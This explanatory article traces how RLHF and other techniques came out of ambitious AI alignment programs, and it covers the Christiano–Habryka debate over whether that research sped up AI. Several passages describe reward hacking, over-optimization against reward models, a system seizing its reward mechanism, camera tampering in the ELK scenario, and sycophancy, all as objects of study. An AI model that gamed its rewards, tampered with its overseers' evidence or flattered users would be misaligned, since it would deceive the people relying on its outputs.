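# Techniques from ambitious AI alignment programs that entered ordinary use

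## What the programs aimed for and what counts as a by-product

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is separate from making the system capable, since a very capable system can effectively pursue the wrong goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites warnings from Alan Turing in 1951 to Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity.

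Several research programs have tried to solve alignment, or one of its hardest parts. They were ambitious in that each sought a complete solution and had a high chance of not finding one. None has reached its goal, but some produced techniques that AI companies and researchers now use for other or smaller purposes. A by-product is a technique that came out of an ambitious program and that people use whether or not the program succeeds.

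### Training, rewards and activations

The systems at issue today are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody programs in grammar or facts. Nanda (2024) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that the network picks up internal structure because the structure helps it predict the next token, and that nothing in training rewards making this structure legible to people. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including false or abusive text, so developers fine-tune it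 by training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of material, such as good answers written by people.

Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, which DeepMind (2017) described as learning by trial and error. The system receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it chooses the outputs. In an Atari game, the reward can be the score. For a language model, the reward is a grade for the text it produces, and someone has to decide where that grade comes from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what formula a programmer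 could use to compute the reward from the robot's sensors. They instead trained a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and used its scores as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward is a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for having less dirt in its camera's view can score as well by covering the camera as by cleaning the table. Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem, because the reward model also has errors and training favors any behavior that exploits them. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with a learned reward in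 place of the game's own. The agents reached superhuman play in two of the games, and the experiments also produced cases of reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues had already found a partial remedy. Collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a system maximizes a reward based on human feedback by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it.

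Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Unlike parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. Anyone with access to the network can read them, but they are not labeled. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, showed one way to find out what information they hold. At successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, they trained a small classifier, which they called a probe, to name the object in a picture from the activations alone. The probe was wrong on 94% of images at an early stage of the network and on 31% at the last. Later layers hold information about the picture in a more usable form, although they cannot contain more of it than earlier layers. Similarly, a person can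 recognize a lion faster from a photograph than from a printout of the bytes in the image file.

### The goals of five programs

| Program | Original goal | Technique now associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | A way to align very capable AI systems built from ordinary machine learning | RLHF, and similar training in which an AI model supplies the judgments |
| Debate | Honest answers to questions far beyond the ability of the person judging them | A game in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge |
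| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | A training method that gets a model to report what it knows, even when its overseers cannot check | Probes trained on activations |
| Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | A full account of how a modern network works, and then a general method for networks of any size | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary |
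| Guaranteed safe AI | AI systems that come with a mathematical, quantitative guarantee of safety | Formal verification of software: machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification |

The researcher Paul Christiano used "prosaic" to describe powerful AI that developers might build from known methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought aligning such a system was probably infeasible and wanted a much deeper theory of intelligence first. Christiano found the case for infeasibility far from compelling and thought work could start at once. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls the simplest plausible strategy: people rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training steers the model toward highly rated actions.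 Christiano expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond. RLHF was one such version, and Christiano worked on it partly so that others would take an interest in fixing its failures.

Human feedback of this kind covers tasks that people cannot do themselves but can judge, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) aimed at tasks that people cannot judge unaided. They hypothesized that two AI systems arguing before a human judge, if both play as well as possible, produce honest information far beyond the judge's own capabilities. They hoped that "debate could resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength". The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than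 refuting a lie, and they left the question of whether this holds in any particular setting to experiment.

ELK is the problem of training a model to report facts that it has worked out and its overseers have not. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a given series of actions. Some actions lead to reassuring footage only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage, but a person watching the footage cannot see it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organization, wanted a method that succeeds in the worst case, however training happens to shape the model internally. When ARC announced the report, it presented ELK as part of a plan for solving alignment as a whole to that standard. In *Prizes for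 ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas, ARC wrote that it suspected better data would not be enough and that a solution would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior. This helps to explain why later work on ELK turned to activations.

The ELK report is unusually frank about its chances of success. Christiano put the probability that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and that of major progress within a year at 25%. The three authors also thought that, even without a full solution, the research might produce by-products in the form of techniques worth combining with other training methods.

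The long-term aim of mechanistic interpretability is to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field as seeking a "granular, causal understanding" of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which engineers can sometimes turn back into something readable. Olah also wrote *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as part of a request for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy. His safety argument there is that testing catches only the failures somebody thought to test for, and that an auditor who could read the network as an algorithm might catch the rest. One of Olah's criteria for complete understanding is that a person should be able to write the network's parameters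 by hand from theory alone.

The field was a long way from that in 2021. The largest mechanism anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. Researchers had accounted for about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which was a far larger share than in any other network. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the job to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it. He thought it would be very hard but perhaps possible.

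Dalrymple and colleagues also distrust testing. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification or at least that its probability of failure is below some bound. The guarantee is only as good as the world model. They present the approach as a family of strategies for solving the technical problem of AI safety "in general", including for systems more intelligent than people. They sound more confident than Christiano or Olah, though they concede that even basic notions such as harm and causation are hard to formalize.

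### Three tests of descent

The pairings in the table are loose. Calling RLHF a by-product of prosaic alignment, or probes a by-product of ELK, is a historical claim, and such claims are easy to make in hindsight. Three tests help check them.

The stated-aim test asks whether the researchers stated the ambitious goal at the time. Only documents from the period count, because people readily find a grander purpose for work that turned out well. RLHF passes because Christiano and colleagues tied their 2017 experiments to worries about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and wrote that communicating people's real objectives to agents would be a significant step toward addressing them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also called removing hand-written goals a step toward safe AI. Passing the test does not mean that safety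 was the only motive, and the 2017 paper is just as plainly about extending reinforcement learning to tasks for which nobody can write down a reward.

Under the transmission test, people, code or citations must have carried the technique from the program into use. People are the best evidence. Christiano describes how members of the OpenAI team that had developed RLHF for language models began to apply it in production. Citations are weaker evidence, since authors also cite out of courtesy or to associate their work with a fashionable line of research, but some are explicit enough to be useful. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the project page of a group that runs experiments on language models, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem the group works on.

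The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply. A technique passes if, without the program, it would have come later or not at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the program, so the evidence is indirect and comes from earlier work on the same idea, other groups close to it, and the opinions of those involved. For RLHF, much of this evidence suggests a modest effect. Christiano and colleagues cite studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and describe their contribution as scaling human feedback up to modern deep learning. Christiano has since written that RLHF was going to be done sooner or later. Even if he is right, "later" could mean a few months or several years, so the test should include an estimate of the delay where the evidence allows.

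The tests give different results for probes. Alain and Bengio introduced their probes in 2016, five years before the ELK report, to understand image classifiers and diagnose faults in training. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) took its problem from the ELK report and its method from Alain and Bengio. These citations connect ELK to later research on probes, so probes pass the transmission test, at least within the laboratory. The probe itself fails the counterfactual test because it existed before the program did. ELK may have hastened a particular use of probes, which is to recover what a model knows when its answers are unreliable. Whether a technique came from a program therefore depends on how narrowly the technique is described, and the claim that probes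 came from ELK is too broad to be true.

### Three levels of adoption

A technique can reach three levels of use, regardless of where it came from. At the lowest level, researchers run experiments with it and publish the results. At the middle level, developers at AI companies rely on it to build, test or monitor their models, even if customers never encounter it. At the highest level, it is part of products that the public uses. This level includes training techniques that shaped the model the public talks to, even though the training procedure doesn't run when a user types a question.

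The lower two levels are hard to tell apart at AI companies, which employ many of the researchers who publish on these techniques. A paper by a company's staff counts here as research unless there is evidence that the company depends on the technique in its regular work. That evidence is often limited, because outsiders learn about internal tools mainly from what the companies disclose. The levels measure only reach, so a technique built into a product used by millions of people may still work poorly.

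## Learning from human preferences: from alignment plan to standard training

RLHF went from simulated robots to a product with a mass audience in about five years. Christiano and colleagues published their experiments in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The researchers who led the early work saw the method as a first step toward harder alignment techniques. Many of its parts came from earlier work in statistics, economics and reinforcement learning.

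### How the method works

Language model training normally begins with demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Paid labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to imitate them. Training on human preferences comes only after this stage.

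The developers then collect comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and several of the model's answers and marks which are better. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers could instead score each answer on a scale, but Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

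The comparisons serve to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r$. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction of which answer a person will pick. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

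$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

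$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula then predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick A. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31, and the training signal pushes A's score up and B's score down with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the labeler picking B. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the signal pushes the scores the opposite way with a strength of 0.73. Moving each score by that full amount would leave A at 0.77 and B at 1.23, and the predicted probability of A would fall to 39%. Real steps are much smaller and average over many comparisons.

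The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them with no person involved. The policy does not receive the raw score, however. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues:

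$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and $\rho$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

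To continue the example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write answer A as the starting model was. The penalty is 0.1 times the logarithm of 20, or 0.30, so A's reward drops from 1.5 to 1.2. The algorithm compares this with the reward it predicted for the prompt. If it predicted 0.9, it raises the probability of the tokens in A, and if it predicted 1.4, it lowers them. Ziegler and colleagues also give the optimal policy under this penalized reward, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Under that policy, the odds of A against B would be about 22,000 times their original value with a $\beta$ of 0.1, but only 2.7 times with a $\beta$ of 1.

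According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful. The penalty also keeps the text coherent, whereas a policy that only maximized a score for cheerfulness would soon write cheerful but incoherent text.

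Most early work on language models used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. Several alternatives now exist. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert considers the data more important to success than the choice of algorithm.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it did. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips that lasted one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The reward model trained alongside the policy, and the system chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed.

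With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On one task, in which a four-legged robot had to walk, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback computed from the true reward. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. The agents did less well on the Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. But in the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the score.

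The team also taught behaviors for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions according to the paper, and about 0.1% according to the abstract for the conference proceedings. Having people judge every interaction would have taken roughly a thousand times as much of their time.

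The method had clear failures. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with simulated feedback. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The evidence from real people is also thin, because each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviors.

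For Christiano, saving human time was the main point. He had written about training AI on human evaluations since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought this was impractical because human judgment was too expensive. They therefore had little interest in its deeper problems. The more elaborate methods he hoped would solve those problems also depended on expensive feedback, so nobody could build them until the simple version worked. Christiano considered using only simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

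### The route to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's early language models, built a prototype on an older type of network, but the results did not justify a larger version. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, planning to start with RLHF and go beyond it with debate. He was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right area to work on, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it.

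That team's first result was the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For simple matters of style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. When trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons, however, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to ones written by people 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers can check for copying quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in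 mind.

Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labelers more than they changed the algorithm. They trained labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches, which made errors easier to catch. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 64,832 comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

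Some of that advantage came from length, since the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, their lead over the human-written summaries shrank by about five percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the team could not afford to have labelers spend as much time on high-quality demonstrations as they spent on comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF improved on imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that paying for comparisons works better than paying for good demonstrations.

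By then the method looked ready for production, and Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. When Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 paper, took over the alignment team. The work produced InstructGPT, which learned from about 40 contractors and from prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

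Other results were more mixed. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but considerably more when asked to be toxic, because it followed instructions better. It showed no less social bias than GPT-3. Training also lowered its scores on several standard language tests, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

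ChatGPT brought this kind of training to the public. Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits the training pipeline as a whole with making ChatGPT so much better than GPT-3. RLHF's contribution is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on demonstrations alone worked better than the best prompts for GPT-3, and that RLHF worked better still. Christiano, however, judged the difference between two later OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, to be real but modest. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, because it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use and that few people had noticed how good language models already were.

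### Earlier work and the tests of descent

The idea of learning what people want from what they choose, which economists call revealed preference, is much older than AI. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumption that preferences are measurable back through Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on probability and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian calculus. It traces the weighing of outcomes by their probability back to *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. The mathematics of reinforcement learning came from control engineering, where the goal, such as using the least energy, usually has an exact definition. RLHF applies the same mathematics to preferences, which have no exact definition. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out that the preferences a reward model compresses into one number shift over time, even during a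 labeling session, and depend on how a screen displays the options.

Closer precursors came from computer science. TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed from 2009, learned a reward function from people who watched an agent and rated what it did. It worked on tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly than an Atari game. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues used people's comparisons of whole attempts at a task, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach. Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short clips the same year, but from simulated people. Both 2012 methods relied on hand-picked features of the task. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an extension of earlier preference-based reinforcement learning. Reward models are also related to the ranking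 systems in search engines, which had long learned from users' clicks.

RLHF met the stated-aim test with the 2017 paper, and the later papers kept the same aim. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as part of a research program to align AI systems with human intentions, and counted it as a success that they had tried alignment techniques on products with real customers. They also wanted customers to find the models more useful, so by 2022 the commercial and alignment motives were hard to separate.

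The evidence that this method passed from alignment research into standard training is unusually strong, and it does not rest on citations alone. Christiano co-wrote all four papers from 2017 to 2022, and the same small group wrote much of the code, managed the labelers and moved the method into production. Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure directly from the two summarization papers.

The counterfactual test gives a weaker result. In 2019, at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues trained a summarization model with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from 2,500 human ratings, and Jaques and colleagues were using people's reactions to improve dialogue models. So the central idea would have reached language models at about the same time without OpenAI's alignment researchers. Those researchers added scale and several years of practical work on data quality,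 areas where other groups were further behind. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that when ChatGPT came out, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. That overstates the gap, since DeepMind had trained a chat model with human feedback in 2022, though Irving had by then moved there from OpenAI.

There were also substitutes for RLHF, such as fine-tuning models on large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, which other groups were doing by 2021. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models trained on two such collections, FLAN and T0, in 78% and 79% of cases. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, but the comparison still suggests that the easiest substitute was noticeably worse. A reasonable guess is that the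 program brought full-scale RLHF forward by one or two years, and chat assistants in general by less. People dispute whether this did more good than harm, since it may also have sped up AI development.

### What became of RLHF by 2026

The three-stage procedure of 2022 is now one recipe among several. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy. If the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, then anyone who knows the two probabilities can work backward to the reward. It equals $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, because only differences count there, which leaves

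$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\rho(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\rho(B)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Developers can now train the policy on the comparisons directly, as if it were the reward model. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B predicts that people will prefer A 53% of the time. If the labeler did prefer A, training widens the gap further. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists two relatives of DPO, including one that needs only a verdict of good or bad on a single answer.

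For some tasks, developers no longer need preferences. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests for a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a November talk, lists three main ways of training a model after pretraining: imitating examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards. Developers combine them over many rounds and may use a reward model or another language model to score new answers. Verifiable rewards have the advantage that correctness does not depend on a labeler's taste, but they offer little help in training a model to give advice or write poems.

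Company documents confirm that human preferences are still in use, but give few details. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the card, the later stages of training aim for behavior that fits a written constitution, so the workers' choices are not the only standard. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a predecessor of the current Gemini 4, lists human-preference data beside instruction data and reinforcement learning data. Neither description specifies how much each kind of data contributes or which algorithm uses it.

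Customers can now also buy preference learning as a service. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how to adapt a Gemini model by uploading prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Google recommends the service for preferences that are hard to capture with labels or examples. A business can use it to adjust a chatbot's tone without being interested in alignment or knowing that the method is connected to it. RLHF and its descendants are thus at the highest level of adoption, since they are used in the models the public uses and sold as a commercial service.

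### Over-optimization and other limits

The best-measured weakness of RLHF is that optimizing a policy too much against the reward model can make its outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against one reward model, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others, and asked labelers to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. For the most heavily optimized policies, the scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. This is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

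Fixed metrics can have the same problem as learned rewards. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. Penalizing drift and collecting fresh comparisons both delay the problem. A better reward model also helps, but its accuracy improves slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

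Reward models also pick up biases, such as a preference for longer summaries. When labelers edited summaries to make them better and shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model did so only 63% of the time. InstructGPT tended to hedge when a question had a plain answer. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

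Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, probably has a similar origin. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, an explainer from November 2026, notes that people sometimes favor answers that match their own views, and that a reward model can learn this bias. Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it gave excessively discouraging or moralizing answers slightly more often. The company still tests for sycophancy several years after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that nobody has fully solved the problem.

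Another limit is that the labelers are a small, unrepresentative group. Those who trained InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of these labelers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, not to human values in general. A separate group of labelers who supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, which is reassuring, but they came from the same contracting firms.

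More labelers would not help where they all make the same mistake. In the 2019 summarization experiment, people rewarded copying because it was easy to check, so the model copied more. Harder tasks leave more room for answers that only look good, a difficulty Christiano had expected from the start. Ouyang and colleagues concede that by working on current models, they do not directly face the problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people. Stiennon and colleagues had already suggested one possible response, which is to train AI systems to help people judge work they cannot easily evaluate alone.

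## The dispute over whether RLHF research did good

Some researchers worked on RLHF to reduce the dangers of AI, but it also made language models easier to use and therefore easier to sell. Some of their colleagues think the work sped up AI development more than it improved safety. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended the work in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most detailed reply came in the comments from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often argue. The two tried to quantify the harm, and their views moved closer together.

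### Christiano's defense

Christiano's main argument is that researchers cannot work productively on the hard problems of alignment until someone has built the basic solution. A working system lets researchers test predictions about how RLHF will fail, and Christiano thought the safety community trusted weak arguments too much. He also valued the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky judged them this way because he had never tried to make such things work.

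More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, also reuse the components of RLHF. In both, AI assistants trained on human feedback help people evaluate other AI systems. Christiano considers them plausible ways to align systems mildly more capable than people.

On whether RLHF sped up AI progress, Christiano argued that it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have built it anyway as its commercial value grew. He also thought that a delay would be worth less than it seemed, because without RLHF people would underestimate language models for longer and invest less, then catch up in a rush once they noticed what the models could do. He expected most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he did not want slower progress early on if it meant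 faster progress then.

If others would soon have built RLHF anyway, the early work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replies that his team built it before it had much commercial value, so alignment research got an early start while companies gained much less. The objection he found most compelling is that researchers could have waited, because most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100.

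Long after publishing the essay, Christiano added a footnote with what he called a wild guess at the downside of his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He thought the work probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days. They cover only his own involvement, not the release of ChatGPT almost two years after he left OpenAI.

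### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a bottleneck to selling language models. Earlier chatbots had got their makers into trouble by saying controversial things, and RLHF gave developers finer control over what a model would say. He estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of that impact.

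Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Many other things had affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3 and decisions by Google's leaders, and he didn't see how they could all have had effects that large. Habryka then explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year and that new products were responsible for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. For his figure to be right, ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

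Most of the argument about money ended once Christiano realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. A follow-up comment also weakened Christiano's first objection. The variances of independent causes add up, and each variance is the square of that cause's typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is therefore room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion.

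They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

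| Quantity | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | About 2% to 5%, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion |
| Delay to AGI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |
| Acceleration from Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days | No estimate |

Most of the gap comes from Habryka's assumption that the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, and so would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest comes from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Habryka said he was very uncertain about the multiplier, and neither he nor Christiano had data that could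 settle it.

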